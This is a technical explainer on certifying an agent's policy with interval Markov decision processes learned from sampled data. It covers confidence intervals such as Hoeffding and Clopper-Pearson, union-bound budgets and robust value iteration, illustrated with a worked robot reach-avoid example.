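# Certifying policies with interval Markov decision processes learned from data

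## What is being certified, and what does the guarantee promise?

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of an agent that acts step by step in a partly random environment. It has states, actions and, for each state and action, a probability distribution over next states. The agent follows a policy, a rule that picks the next action from the current state or from the whole history so far. When the probabilities are known, programs called probabilistic model checkers, such as PRISM and Storm, can compute how likely the policy is to meet its requirements, for example to bring a drone to its target without a collision.

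In practice the probabilities are often unknown, and people learn about them by observing the system's transitions. This leaves two kinds of uncertainty, which Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026) illustrate with a coin in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*. Aleatory uncertainty is about how the next toss will fall, and it remains even when the coin's bias is known exactly. Uncertainty about the bias itself is epistemic, and more tosses reduce it. A certificate separates the two by giving a lower bound on the probability that the policy meets its requirement, together with the confidence, over the random draw of the data, that the bound holds.

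### Policies, runs and requirements

A policy settles every choice of action, so only chance is left. The MDP under a policy is therefore an ordinary Markov chain, called the induced chain. If the policy picks action a in state s with probability π(s, a), the chain moves from s to s′ with probability

Σₐ π(s, a) · P(s, a, s′),

where P(s, a, s′) is the MDP's own transition probability. Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, give the same construction for policies that remember the past. Each state of the chain is then a whole history, and the chain is infinite. Either way, every finite run has a definite probability, which is the product of the probabilities of its steps.

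A small example can illustrate the whole method. A robot starts in state s0, where the policy always picks the same action. That action takes the robot to a goal with probability 0.6, into a hazard with probability 0.1, and back to s0 with probability 0.3. The robot cannot leave the goal or the hazard. It reaches the goal on the first step with probability 0.6, on the second with probability 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18, and so on. The total probability v of reaching the goal satisfies v = 0.6 + 0.3v, so v = 0.6/0.7, or about 0.857. Whoever has to certify the policy does not know this true value.

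Requirements like "get to the goal" are temporal, because they concern the whole run and not a single state. A reach requirement is met if the run enters a target set eventually, or within a fixed number of steps. An avoid requirement is met if the run never enters a bad set, and a reach-avoid requirement is met if the run reaches the target without entering the bad set on the way. The satisfaction probability is the probability that a run under the policy meets the requirement. In the example, the robot reaches the goal within two steps with probability 0.78. Without a step limit, all three requirements have the same satisfaction probability in the example, because the robot is certain to leave s0 eventually. If it always returned to s0, the probabilities would differ, because it would avoid the hazard with probability 1 and reach the goal with probability 0.

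Some requirements can't be completed in a finite time. For example, designers may require a patrolling drone to return to its charging station infinitely often. Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for such conditions, with operators for "always", "eventually" and "until". A model checker can translate an LTL formula into an automaton, a finite machine that follows the run and tracks what remains to be satisfied, and then analyse it together with the MDP. Bahmani, Paul and colleagues (2026) did this in *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* for models of a drone and a spacecraft, the largest of which had 14.9 million transitions. One of their requirements was that the vehicle eventually stay in its target region permanently and never deadlock.

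### Why one estimated model is not enough

The simplest way to handle unknown probabilities is to replace each one with an observed frequency and check the resulting model as if it were correct. Suppose the robot's designers require a satisfaction probability of at least 0.9, but the policy's true probability is only 0.857. An engineer tries the action twenty times from s0. The robot reaches the goal thirteen times, hits the hazard once and returns to s0 six times. In the model estimated from these trials, the robot reaches the goal with probability 13/14, about 0.929, so the policy passes.

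With twenty samples, the estimated value is 0.9 or more in about 39 percent of data sets. In 12 percent of all data sets the hazard never appears, so the estimated model puts the robot's chance of success at exactly 1. In each of these cases the model checker correctly computes the value for the estimated MDP, but that MDP differs from the true one.

Choosing the policy with the same data makes this worse. Suppose s0 offers ten actions, all with the same true probabilities as before, and the engineer samples each one twenty times and keeps the one with the highest estimated value. That estimate is at least 0.9 in more than 99 percent of data sets, although none of the ten actions meets the standard. Optimising over an estimated model tends to select actions whose values are overestimated, and a model with thousands of states and actions has many of these.

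### Models with intervals

An interval MDP has the same states and actions as an ordinary MDP, but it gives each transition probability a lower and an upper bound to represent the uncertainty that remains after learning from data. A distribution over next states fits the intervals if every probability lies within its bounds. Because the probabilities must sum to 1, such a distribution exists only if the lower bounds for each state and action add up to at most 1 and the upper bounds to at least 1.

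The interval MDP thus represents a family of ordinary MDPs. To find the worst of them, researchers imagine an opponent called nature. Each time the policy picks an action, nature picks a distribution that fits the intervals, aiming to minimize the satisfaction probability. In the definition that Bahmani and colleagues use, nature sees the whole run so far and may choose differently each time the run returns to the same state. A real environment with fixed probabilities cannot vary in this way, so the opponent is stronger than it needs to be. For a memoryless policy and a reach requirement without a step limit, this extra freedom does not let nature lower the probability any further, a result that Suilen and colleagues trace to earlier work on interval Markov chains. With a step limit, it can, because the most harmful distribution in a state may depend on how many steps remain.

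The idea comes from research on planning in the 1990s. *Markov Decision Processes with Imprecise Transition Probabilities* (White and Eldeib, 1994) described each distribution by a set of linear inequalities and noted that this form suited statistical confidence limits. Givan, Leach and Dean then defined the interval version in *Bounded Parameter Markov Decision Processes* (1997), with upper and lower bounds on transition probabilities and rewards, and gave the full account in the journal article *Bounded-parameter Markov decision processes* (2000). They meant the intervals to express uncertainty about the parameters or to cover the differences between states that a modeller had merged into one. Their procedure, interval policy evaluation, computes the tightest bounds on a given policy's value that hold in every MDP within the intervals. Wu and Koutsoukos (2008) extended the approach to the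 probability of reaching a set of states.

Bounds that come from data turn this into a certification method with three steps, which Kueffner and colleagues name sample, infer and solve:

1. Sample the unknown MDP and count how often each transition occurs.
2. Infer a confidence interval for every transition probability from the counts, which gives an interval MDP.
3. Solve the interval MDP for the lowest and the highest satisfaction probability that nature can bring about. A variant of ordinary dynamic programming, robust value iteration, does this.

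Suppose a larger sample gives the intervals below for the robot. In the worst case, the probability of the hazard is at its upper bound, the probability of the goal is at its lower bound, and the remaining probability goes to the return.

| Next state | True probability | Interval | Worst choice for the policy | Best choice for the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 0.6 | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
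| Hazard | 0.1 | 0.05 to 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Back to s0 | 0.3 | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Probability of reaching the goal | 0.857 | | 0.769 | 0.933 |

The certificate is 0.769, which is 0.5/0.65. If the designers require 0.75, the policy passes. If they require 0.95, it fails, since even the most favourable model gives only 0.933. If they require 0.9, the data are inconclusive, because 0.9 lies between these two bounds. A lower bound below the target is no evidence that the policy is bad, because the shortfall may come entirely from the width of the intervals.

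### From the intervals to the true environment

A short derivation connects the worst case in the model to the real system. Let M be the true MDP, D the data, and I(D) the interval MDP learned from D. For a policy π and a requirement φ, let Pr(M, π, φ) be the probability that π satisfies φ in M.

The certifier first fixes δ, the tolerable total error probability, and divides it among the intervals. With N transitions, each interval can be built to have at most a δ/N chance of missing its true probability. The chance that at least one interval misses is then at most N · δ/N = δ by the union bound (the probability that any of several events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities), which does not require the intervals to be independent. So with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the data, every true probability lies in its interval, and M is one of the models in I(D).

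The second ingredient involves no statistics. If M lies in I(D), then playing M's own probabilities is one of the options open to nature. A minimum over all options cannot be larger than the result of any one of them, so

min over nature in I(D) of the satisfaction probability ≤ Pr(M, π, φ).

The same reasoning with a maximum gives the upper bound. Badings (2025) calls this the "sandwich lemma" in *Robust Verification of Stochastic Systems* and considers it too obvious to need a proof. Together, the two ingredients guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the computed worst case is a true lower bound.

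The guarantee can fail only if M falls outside I(D), an event defined without reference to π or φ. Whenever M is inside, the inequality holds for every policy and every requirement simultaneously. An engineer may therefore use the data to compute the policy with the best worst case, then certify that policy with the same data, without a held-out test set. In the example with ten actions there are thirty transitions, so each interval gets a budget of δ/30 instead of δ/3. This makes the intervals somewhat wider, but the bound holds for whichever action the engineer chooses.

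The guarantee also covers all requirements at once. The designers can ask about reaching the goal, then about reaching it within ten steps, then about an LTL formula that nobody had thought of when the data were collected, and all the answers are simultaneously correct with probability at least 1 − δ. *What Are the Odds?* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) likewise separates learning all transition probabilities, which involves no requirement, from bounding one property, where the requirement is used only when the interval MDP is solved. Some of the paper's techniques for reducing the number of samples give up part of this generality because they rely on a particular requirement, for instance by allocating no confidence budget to transitions that cannot affect it.

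Much of the literature studies a slightly different quantity, the highest satisfaction probability that any policy can achieve. The interval MDP bounds this too. Maximizing the worst-case probability over all policies gives a lower bound, and maximizing the best-case probability gives an upper bound. For someone about to deploy a particular policy, the lower bound for that policy matters most.

The proof assumes that the environment is an MDP with fixed probabilities on the stated set of states. If the robot's chance of slipping depends on the battery level and the state doesn't include that level, there is no single true probability for an interval to contain. The proof also assumes that the policy will run in the same environment that produced the samples.

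### Two probabilities that are easy to confuse

A finished certificate might read "satisfaction probability at least 0.769, with confidence 95 percent". If the bound is correct, at least 769 in every 1,000 runs of the robot will reach the goal in the long run, and up to 231 may end in the hazard. The confidence means that if many engineers each collected their own data and applied the same method, at least 95 percent of them would obtain a correct bound. More data can push the confidence towards 1 and narrow the intervals, but the policy's true satisfaction probability will stay at 0.857.

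No amount of data can raise the confidence to 1. As Meggendorfer and colleagues point out, a die that has shown the same face in a million rolls may still be fair, though the chance is tiny. The confidence also doesn't limit the size of the error. In the 5 percent of data sets for which the certified bound is wrong, the true value may be just below it or far below it.

The argument does not prove that a certificate already obtained has a 95 percent chance of being correct. Suppose again that the designers deploy the robot only if its certified value is at least 0.9. Its true value is 0.857, so every certificate that meets this threshold is false. The guarantee ensures that at most 5 percent of data sets produce such a certificate, but the error rate among those certificates is 100 percent. Selection also matters when a team discards disappointing data and starts again. Over ten independent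 attempts, each with a 5 percent chance of error, the chance of at least one misleading certificate is about 40 percent. The guarantee in this form applies when the team fixes the size of the data set beforehand and uses the data regardless of the result.

Correctness and precision are also separate. Such guarantees are usually called "probably approximately correct" (PAC), where "probably" refers to the confidence 1 − δ and "approximately" to the precision ε, the permitted error or width of the result. An interval from 0 to 1 is always correct but useless. In *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games*, Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger (2019) proved that a user can stop their algorithm at any moment and obtain an interval for the optimal value that is correct with the stated confidence, but the proof does not guarantee a width below 1. In their experiments,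 when the algorithm did not know which transitions were possible, the width was still 1 after thirty minutes on five of the sixteen benchmarks and had fallen below 0.1 on six.

Precise transition probabilities do not guarantee a precise answer either. Suppose the robot's action instead reaches the goal with probability 0.006, the hazard with 0.001, and otherwise returns to s0. The true value is still 0.857. If every interval extends just 0.001 to either side of the true probability, the worst case has a goal probability of 0.005 and a hazard probability of 0.002, which lowers the value to 5/7, about 0.714. The robot passes through s0 more than a hundred times on average before it leaves, so a tiny error in each step adds up to a large one over the run. The certificate is still correct, but the bound it gives is weak.

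### Where the samples come from

How strong a certificate can be depends heavily on how the certifier gets its data. Kueffner and colleagues distinguish three kinds of access. The most generous lets the certifier place the system in any state, try any action there and observe the next state, any number of times. Some simulators allow this, and the certifier can then take more samples wherever the intervals are too wide.

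More often, each run has to start from the system's initial state. The certifier chooses the actions and can reset at any time, but a state that comes up in one run out of a thousand yields few samples even after many runs. The number of visits to each state is also random, so the statistical analysis has to account for that. The data can come from a different policy than the one being certified, because the distribution over next states depends only on the current state and action. For example, a policy that seeks out rarely visited states can supply data for certifying a cautious policy.

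With a fixed data set, such as the logs of a system already in service, the certifier cannot influence which states and actions are sampled. The transfer argument still applies, but the guarantee it gives may be too weak to be useful. If nobody ever tried some action in s0, the data put no constraint on where it leads, and in the worst case it takes any policy that uses it straight into the hazard. Useful certificates are then available only for policies that mostly keep to states and actions that appear often in the logs.

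The certifier may know the support of each transition distribution in advance (a grey box) or not (a black box). The support is the set of next states with non-zero probability. Either case can occur with any of the three kinds of access to samples.

Under all three, the certificate concerns the policy after deployment and gives no protection during data collection. Someone must either let the robot run into the hazard a number of times or accept a wide interval around its chance of doing so. Kueffner and colleagues state that their method explores unsafe states. For systems that must stay safe while they learn, they refer to other techniques, such as shielding, in which a monitor blocks the agent's dangerous actions.

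## How do transition counts become probability intervals?

Suppose the certifier has sampled a state-action pair n times, by whatever method, and one possible next state came up k times. Each sample leads to that state independently with the same unknown probability p, so k is distributed like the number of heads in n tosses of a biased coin. The observed frequency is p̂ = k/n. From n and k, the certifier must compute an interval that contains p with probability at least 1 − δ.

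The coverage of an interval is the probability that it contains p. For any given p, we can compute the coverage exactly by constructing the interval for each of the n + 1 possible counts and adding up the binomial probabilities of the counts whose interval contains p. Since p is unknown, the coverage has to be at least 1 − δ for every p between 0 and 1. Sampling until the interval looks narrow enough, instead of fixing n in advance, needs a different construction.

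### Hoeffding's interval

The simplest valid interval comes from an inequality that Hoeffding published in 1963 and that Okamoto had already proved for coin tosses. Let X be 1 if a sample leads to the chosen state and 0 otherwise. Markov's inequality states that a non-negative quantity exceeds t times its mean with probability at most 1/t. Applied to the exponential of s·n(p̂ − p), for any positive s, it gives

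Pr(p̂ − p ≥ c) ≤ e^(−snc) · (E[e^(s(X − p))])ⁿ.

The expectation in the brackets is at most e^(s²/8), a bound that rests on the fact that a quantity confined between 0 and 1 has variance at most 1/4. The right-hand side is then at most e^(n(s²/8 − sc)), which is smallest at s = 4c. Hence

Pr(p̂ − p ≥ c) ≤ e^(−2nc²),

and the same bound holds for errors in the other direction. Allowing each direction a probability of δ/2 and solving for c gives the half-width

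c = √(ln(2/δ) / (2n)).

The interval runs from p̂ − c to p̂ + c, cut off at 0 and 1. Halving c takes four times as many samples. Because c doesn't depend on k, a rare transition gets the same margin as a common one.

### Dividing the confidence budget

With the budget of δ/N that the union bound gives each of the N intervals, the half-width becomes

c = √(ln(2N/δ) / (2n)),

with N inside the logarithm. Going from three transitions to three million at δ = 0.05 raises ln(2N/δ) from 4.8 to 18.6. Each state-action pair then needs about 3.9 times as many samples for the same width. The cost is so low because the chance of a large error falls exponentially with n. Chebyshev's inequality, which uses only the variance, gives a chance that falls as 1/n, and with it the same step would take a million times as many samples per pair. A larger model still has more pairs to sample, and that cost is not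 logarithmic.

The budget can be split unevenly over transitions. Kueffner and colleagues first divide it equally among the state-action pairs and then divide each pair's share among its successors. Because samples from different pairs are independent, the certifier could multiply the probabilities of being correct instead of adding the probabilities of error with a union bound, but Meggendorfer and colleagues found that this saves only about 1 percent of the samples.

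Suppose the robot's engineer tries the action 1,000 times from s0, and the robot reaches the goal 600 times, hits the hazard 100 times and returns to s0 300 times. With δ = 0.05 split over three transitions, each interval may miss the true value with probability 0.0167, and the half-width is c = √(ln 120 / 2000), or about 0.049. The intervals are [0.551, 0.649] for the goal, [0.051, 0.149] for the hazard and [0.251, 0.349] for the return. In the worst case the goal has probability 0.551 and the hazard 0.149, which certifies a satisfaction probability of 0.551/0.700, or 0.787. The best case is 0.927. With the twenty trials of the earlier example, c is 0.346 and the engineer can certify only 0.434.

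### Inverting the binomial test

Hoeffding's inequality holds for any quantity between 0 and 1, and a coin toss doesn't need that generality. Clopper and Pearson had worked directly with the binomial distribution in 1934. Their interval keeps every candidate value of p under which the observed count would not be too surprising in either direction. Its lower end L and upper end U solve

Pr(k or more successes in n trials, if p = L) = δ/2,

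Pr(k or fewer successes in n trials, if p = U) = δ/2.

The lower end L is the δ/2 quantile of the beta distribution with parameters k and n − k + 1, or 0 if k = 0. The upper end U is the 1 − δ/2 quantile of the beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k, or 1 if k = n.

The coverage follows from the definition. L lies above the true p only if k is so large that, under p, a count of at least k has probability below δ/2. Such values of k together have probability at most δ/2. By the same argument, U lies below p with probability at most δ/2, so the interval misses p with probability at most δ.

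It also never extends beyond Hoeffding's. If p were p̂ − c, Hoeffding's inequality would put the probability of k or more successes at δ/2 or less. The exact probability rises with p, so L, the value of p at which it equals δ/2, is at least p̂ − c. The same argument applies to the upper end. The gain is largest when the variance p(1 − p) is far below the bound of 1/4. In the example, the variance is 0.24 for the goal and 0.21 for the return, but only 0.09 for the hazard.

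| Next state | Count | Hoeffding | Clopper-Pearson | Reduction in width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 600 | 0.551 to 0.649 | 0.562 to 0.637 | 23% |
| Hazard | 100 | 0.051 to 0.149 | 0.078 to 0.125 | 53% |
| Back to s0 | 300 | 0.251 to 0.349 | 0.266 to 0.336 | 28% |
| Probability of reaching the goal | | 0.787 to 0.927 | 0.818 to 0.890 | 49% |

Hoeffding's interval for the hazard would need more than 4,400 samples, instead of 1,000, to match the Clopper-Pearson interval. If the designers require a satisfaction probability of 0.9, the Clopper-Pearson bounds show that the policy fails, while the Hoeffding bounds from the same data are inconclusive.

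The gap widens for even rarer events. If the hazard had never appeared in the 1,000 trials, the Clopper-Pearson upper bound U would satisfy (1 − U)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.0083, which gives U = 0.0048, about a tenth of Hoeffding's 0.049. With a count of zero, the Clopper-Pearson bound shrinks roughly as 1/n, while Hoeffding's shrinks only as 1/√n.

The empirical Bernstein interval also exploits a small variance, but estimates it from the data. In the form Kueffner and colleagues give, its half-width is √(2σ̂² ln(3/δ)/n) + 7 ln(3/δ)/(3(n − 1)), where σ̂² is the sample variance. With the robot's data, the half-width is 0.043 for the hazard, slightly narrower than Hoeffding's, and 0.062 for the goal, which is wider. The second term, which accounts for the variance being unknown, removes most of the benefit at this sample size.

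Because counts are whole numbers, the Clopper-Pearson interval's coverage usually exceeds 1 − δ, which makes the interval somewhat wider than necessary. The Blyth-Still-Casella and Wang intervals are also valid and are shorter in a specific sense, but *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) describes them as intricate to implement and says they require a great deal of computation. Meggendorfer and colleagues proved that a scenario-based interval developed for continuous systems is a Clopper-Pearson interval with its budget divided by a further factor of n.

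### Intervals that cover too rarely

Most introductory textbooks give the Wald interval, p̂ ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where z is a quantile of the normal distribution, 1.96 for 95 percent. It relies on a normal approximation to the binomial distribution and uses the estimated variance as if it were exact. When k = 0, the interval shrinks to the single point 0 for every z. If the true hazard probability is 0.1, 12 percent of twenty-trial data sets contain no hazard, and the interval misses the true value in all of them, so its coverage is below 88 percent at any nominal confidence. Budde and colleagues built a model in which a very rare outcome carries a very large reward, and computed the corresponding normal interval for the mean reward from 500 runs. At a nominal 95 percent, the interval contained the true mean about 39 percent of the time.

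The Wilson score interval, from 1927, is much better. It includes every value q within z standard errors of p̂, and computes the standard error from q instead of p̂, so it doesn't shrink to zero width when k = 0. It can still fail for rare events. Suppose a transition has probability 0.00017 and the certifier takes 1,000 samples. If the transition occurs even once, the lower end of the 95 percent interval is at least about 0.00018, which is above the true value. The interval therefore contains the true probability only when the transition never occurs, which happens in 84 percent of data sets.

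Agresti and Coull argued in *Approximate is better than "exact" for interval estimation of binomial proportions* (1998) that the Clopper-Pearson interval covers too often, while Wilson's stays close to the nominal level even in very small samples. They also proposed adding about two successes and two failures to the data and then applying the Wald formula. Like Wilson's interval, the result comes close to the nominal coverage but does not guarantee it for every p. Preferring these approximate intervals is sensible for someone who estimates many unrelated proportions and wants the stated confidence to be about right overall.

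Good average coverage over all values of p is not enough for a certificate. The union bound adds up the probabilities that the intervals miss the true transition probabilities of one particular MDP, and average coverage does not limit that sum. Meggendorfer and colleagues and Budde and colleagues both reject the Wald, Wilson and Agresti-Coull intervals for this reason. Averaging over p in effect treats it as random. Bayesian intervals do the same, and they need a prior distribution that the certifier must be able to justify.

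Such intervals are still common in practice. Budde and colleagues surveyed tools that estimate probabilities by simulating whole runs, which poses the same statistical problem. Of the eight tools that accept a fixed number of runs, five used a valid interval by default, and three of those five used Hoeffding's. PRISM's default was a Student's t interval, which is closely related to Wald's.

A standard repair for Wilson's interval is the continuity correction, which allows for the fact that counts are whole numbers. It keeps a candidate q if

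|p̂ − q| ≤ z√(q(1 − q)/n) + 1/(2n),

so it widens the tolerance by half a count. For the robot's data the result agrees with Clopper-Pearson to within 0.001. The 2024 text of *What Are the Odds?* lists the corrected interval among the methods whose coverage is sufficient for every p. Budde and colleagues, a group that includes all three of its authors, later reported that this is not so: the coverage falls short at high confidence levels when p is close to 0 or 1.

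Large MDPs combine these conditions, because dividing the error budget raises the confidence required of each interval and many transitions are rare. Suppose 500 transitions share δ = 0.05, so that each interval may miss with probability 0.0001, and one of them has a true probability of 0.000015. A single occurrence in 1,000 samples puts the lower end of the corrected Wilson interval at 0.0000155, just above the true probability. The interval therefore misses in about 1.5 percent of data sets, 150 times its budget. Because the lower end is too high, the certificate is too optimistic when the policy relies on the rare transition to reach its goal. The Clopper-Pearson lower end for the same count is 0.00000005. Budde and colleagues recommend Clopper-Pearson, and for a certificate its proof of coverage matters more than any small advantage in width that Wilson's interval may have.

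### One region for the whole distribution

Separate intervals ignore the fact that the probabilities of all successors come from the same samples and must sum to 1. The certifier can instead bound the error of the whole distribution at once, using its L1 distance from the observed frequencies, which is the sum of the absolute differences over all successors. Weissman and colleagues proved a suitable inequality in 2003. With m successors, the true distribution lies with probability at least 1 − δ within a distance of

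√(2 ln((2ᵐ − 2)/δ) / n)

of the observed one. The term 2ᵐ − 2 comes from another union bound. The L1 distance is twice the largest error in the probability of any set of successors, and there are 2ᵐ − 2 sets other than the empty set and the full set. The proof applies Hoeffding's inequality to each of them. Two well-known reinforcement learning algorithms, MBIE (model-based interval estimation) and UCRL2, use regions of this kind, called L1 balls, to decide where to explore.

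For the robot, the L1 ball and the three Hoeffding intervals allow exactly the same distributions. With m = 3 and δ = 0.05, the ball's radius is 0.098, exactly twice the Hoeffding half-width of 0.049. This makes the two sets equal because when three errors sum to zero, the largest absolute error is always half the sum of the absolute errors. Meggendorfer and colleagues show that with two successors, the L1 ball is equivalent to one Hoeffding interval with the undivided budget.

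With more successors, the Hoeffding intervals and the L1 ball give different bounds. With ten equally likely successors, 1,000 samples and δ = 0.05 for the state-action pair, nature can raise the probability of a single hazardous successor by 0.055 within the Hoeffding intervals and by 0.070 within the L1 ball. If five of the ten are hazards, nature can raise all five at once within the intervals, by a total of 0.27, but the L1 ball still permits a total of only 0.070. Clopper-Pearson intervals reduce the 0.055 to 0.029 and the 0.27 to about 0.12.

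Intervals are more conservative than the L1 ball when harm is spread over many successors, because they allow all the errors to reach their limits together. The L1 ball is more conservative when harm is concentrated in one successor, because it allows the entire error to fall there. Like Hoeffding's bound, it also doesn't tighten when the variance is small, and its radius grows roughly with the square root of the number of successors. Meggendorfer and colleagues favour intervals, citing earlier work by Wienhöft and others that splits each action into a series of steps with two successors each. With only two successors, the L1 ball has no advantage over Hoeffding intervals, which the certifier can replace with Clopper-Pearson intervals.

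### What a better interval saves

Meggendorfer and colleagues compared the methods on whole models by how many samples each needs to bring every transition's interval down to a given width. They used several variants of nine benchmark models, including network protocols and a Mars rover, with δ = 0.1 and a hundred widths between 0.0001 and 0.1. The baseline divided δ evenly and applied Hoeffding's inequality. Clopper-Pearson reduced the number of samples by an average factor of 1.28, or 22 percent, and Wilson's interval with continuity correction by 1.29. Both factors ranged from 1.20 to 1.44 across the models. Meggendorfer and colleagues report total savings of up to two orders of magnitude in both the 2024 text and the abstract of the 2025 conference version, but most of that comes from exploiting the structure of the model.

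The factor depends mainly on the number of transitions. For very narrow intervals, the ratio between Hoeffding's sample size and Wilson's approaches

2 ln(2/α) / z²,

where α is the budget of a single interval and z the matching normal quantile. For one interval at 95 percent confidence this is 1.92. Budde and colleagues give a similar comparison for Clopper-Pearson: a half-width of 0.01 takes 18,445 samples with Hoeffding's inequality and at most 9,701 with Clopper-Pearson. As α shrinks the ratio falls towards 1, because far out in the tail Hoeffding's exponential bound becomes nearly as good as the normal approximation. The benchmarks follow this pattern. The smallest model, with 52 transitions, had the factor of 1.44, and the largest, with 299,024, had 1.20.

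These factors apply when planning before data collection, when the certifier doesn't know p and has to allow for p̂ = 1/2, where all three intervals are widest. After collection, the width depends on the actual counts. That is why the robot's hazard, which occurs in a tenth of the trials, gains a factor of more than four, and why a model with many rare transitions can gain far more from the exact interval than the benchmarks do on average.

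## How is a temporal property checked against every model in the intervals?

An interval MDP usually contains infinitely many ordinary MDPs, so no program can check them one at a time. Dynamic programming instead gives every state a value, here the lowest satisfaction probability that nature can cause from that state, and computes it from the values of the possible next states. Iyengar, in *Robust Dynamic Programming*, and Nilim and El Ghaoui, in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, independently developed the theory in 2005 for rewards that are discounted or collected over a fixed number of steps. The same method works for the probability of reaching a target, and computing that probability is the core of the methods for temporal logic.

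### The robust Bellman equation

Take a reach requirement without a step limit and a memoryless policy π. Let Δ(s, a) be the set of distributions that fit the intervals of state s and action a. Target states have value 1, and states from which the policy cannot reach the target have value 0. Every other state satisfies

V(s) = Σₐ π(s, a) · min { Σ p(s′) · V(s′) : p in Δ(s, a) },

where the inner sum runs over the next states s′. In the ordinary Bellman equation, the known distribution stands in place of the minimum. Robust value iteration starts with 0 everywhere outside the target and applies the right-hand side again and again. After i updates, V(s) is the lowest probability with which nature can let the run reach the target within i steps. The values therefore never fall, and they converge to the smallest solution of the equation.

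Each update contains a minimisation over Δ(s, a), which nature can solve by sorting, as Suilen and colleagues set out:

1. Sort the possible next states by their current value, lowest first.
2. Give each next state its lower bound.
3. Go through the list from the lowest value and raise each probability to its upper bound until the total is 1. The last state to be raised usually gets only part of its interval.

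No other distribution gives a smaller sum, because any other distribution has some probability that could be moved to a lower-valued state, which would reduce the sum.

In the running example, with 1,000 samples and Hoeffding intervals, the worst-case order is hazard (value 0), s0, goal (value 1). Their lower bounds are 0.051, 0.251 and 0.551, which leaves 0.147 to distribute. The hazard gets 0.098, which brings it to its upper bound of 0.149. The remaining 0.049 goes to s0, which ends at 0.300, and the goal stays at 0.551. The successive values of s0 start 0.551, 0.716, 0.766 and converge to 0.787, the solution of V = 0.551 + 0.3V. For the best case, the program sorts in the opposite order. The goal then gets 0.649, s0 gets 0.300 again and the hazard gets 0.051, so the value of s0 is 0.649/0.7, or 0.927.

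If an L1 ball replaces the intervals, the worst case shifts probability equal to half the ball's radius from the highest-valued next states to the lowest-valued one.

With several unknown values, the inner step has to use the current estimates to decide the order. Jiang, Zhao and Coogan, in *Local-Global Interval MDPs for Efficient Motion Planning with Learnable Uncertainty*, give an example on a two-by-two grid with a start, a hazard, a goal and an empty cell. Each action aims at a neighbouring cell and reaches it with a probability between 0.75 and 1, while each of the other three cells has an interval from 0 to 0.2. From the empty cell the robot aims at the goal. Nature gives the goal its minimum of 0.75, puts 0.2 on the hazard and puts the last 0.05 on the start, which has the next lowest value. From the start the robot aims at the empty cell, and nature does the same. Hence

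V(empty) = 0.75 + 0.05 · V(start),

V(start) = 0.75 · V(empty) + 0.05 · V(start),

and the values are 0.781 for the empty cell and 0.616 for the start.

### Checking one policy and finding the best one

The equation above checks a policy that somebody has already chosen. To find the policy with the highest worst case, the program replaces the average over the policy's actions with a maximum:

V(s) = maxₐ min { Σ p(s′) · V(s′) : p in Δ(s, a) }.

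The policy that is best under the observed frequencies can do poorly in the worst case. Suppose s0 offers a second action, which the engineer has tried only twenty times, with thirteen goals, one hazard and six returns. δ = 0.05 is now split across six transitions, and the Hoeffding half-widths are 0.052 for the first action and 0.370 for the second. The observed frequencies favor the second action, 0.929 to 0.857, but its worst case is only 0.400, against 0.782 for the first. The robust policy therefore uses the first action, which has more data behind it.

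Checking a fixed memoryless policy is also easier in theory, since only nature's choices remain. A result about probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) covers this case. PCTL attaches probability thresholds to states and allows nesting, as in "with probability at least 0.9, the robot reaches a state from which it returns to base with probability at least 0.99". Puggelli, Li and colleagues (2013), in *Polynomial-Time Verification of PCTL Properties of MDPs with Convex Uncertainties*, proved that a program can verify such formulas on interval MDPs in polynomial time, where earlier work had only placed the problem in co-NP. Their method uses duality to make nature's minimisation part of one larger optimisation problem, so the program never has to list nature's options.

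A PCTL threshold must hold for every policy, so checking it means assuming the worst choice of both actions and probabilities. In the search for the best robust policy, actions are instead chosen to help meet the requirement while probabilities are chosen to hinder it, so the problem becomes a stochastic game between two players. Suilen and colleagues cite Iyengar's observation that the linear program for ordinary MDPs then becomes nonconvex. Dynamic programming still works, and interval MDPs have an optimal policy that is memoryless and deterministic.

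### Independence between state-action pairs

Both equations let nature minimise separately for each state-action pair. This is correct only if a choice in one pair never restricts the choices in another, an assumption called rectangularity. The set of all models is then the Cartesian product of the sets Δ(s, a), and a minimisation over whole models splits into many small ones. Without rectangularity, nature's best choice in one state may depend on its choices in other states. Suilen and colleagues summarise results by Wiesemann and others showing that evaluating a policy for discounted reward then becomes NP-hard in general, even when the set of models is convex.

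The drawback is that the family contains models that no real environment could match. Suppose the chance w of a gust of wind is the same everywhere and lies between 0.2 and 0.4. In the first cell of the robot's route a gust blows the robot into a hazard, and in the second only a gust carries it to the goal. For any single w the robot succeeds with probability (1 − w) · w, which is at least 0.16. The interval MDP allows the chance of a gust to be 0.4 in the first cell and 0.2 in the second, so its worst-case success probability is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. This bound is valid, because the interval MDP also includes every model in which the two chances are equal, but it is lower than necessary. Models with shared parameters can give a tighter bound.

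*Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on the model checker Storm, gives a larger example with about 22,500 states. It models a children's game in which the players throw a die to collect fruit before a raven reaches the orchard. With a fair die, the best strategy wins with probability 0.6314. When each face has a probability between 5/36 and 7/36, Storm computes 0.4315 in its robust mode and 0.7961 in its cooperative mode, where nature helps the players. Nature can load the die differently in each state where the players throw it, for instance to favour a fruit whose tree is already empty. A single die can't change its loading between throws, so the probability of winning with the worst fixed die in the intervals is probably higher than 0.4315.

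Iyengar called the uncertainty static if nature must repeat its choice whenever the same state and action recur, and dynamic if it may change it. The distinction doesn't matter for a reach requirement without a step limit, because nature has an optimal response that depends only on the current state and action.

### When the iteration can stop

Value iteration usually needs infinitely many updates to reach its limit, so a program has to stop early. A common rule is to stop when no value changes by more than a small threshold. For a reach requirement, the certificate remains valid after stopping early because every computed value is a lower bound, apart from rounding errors.

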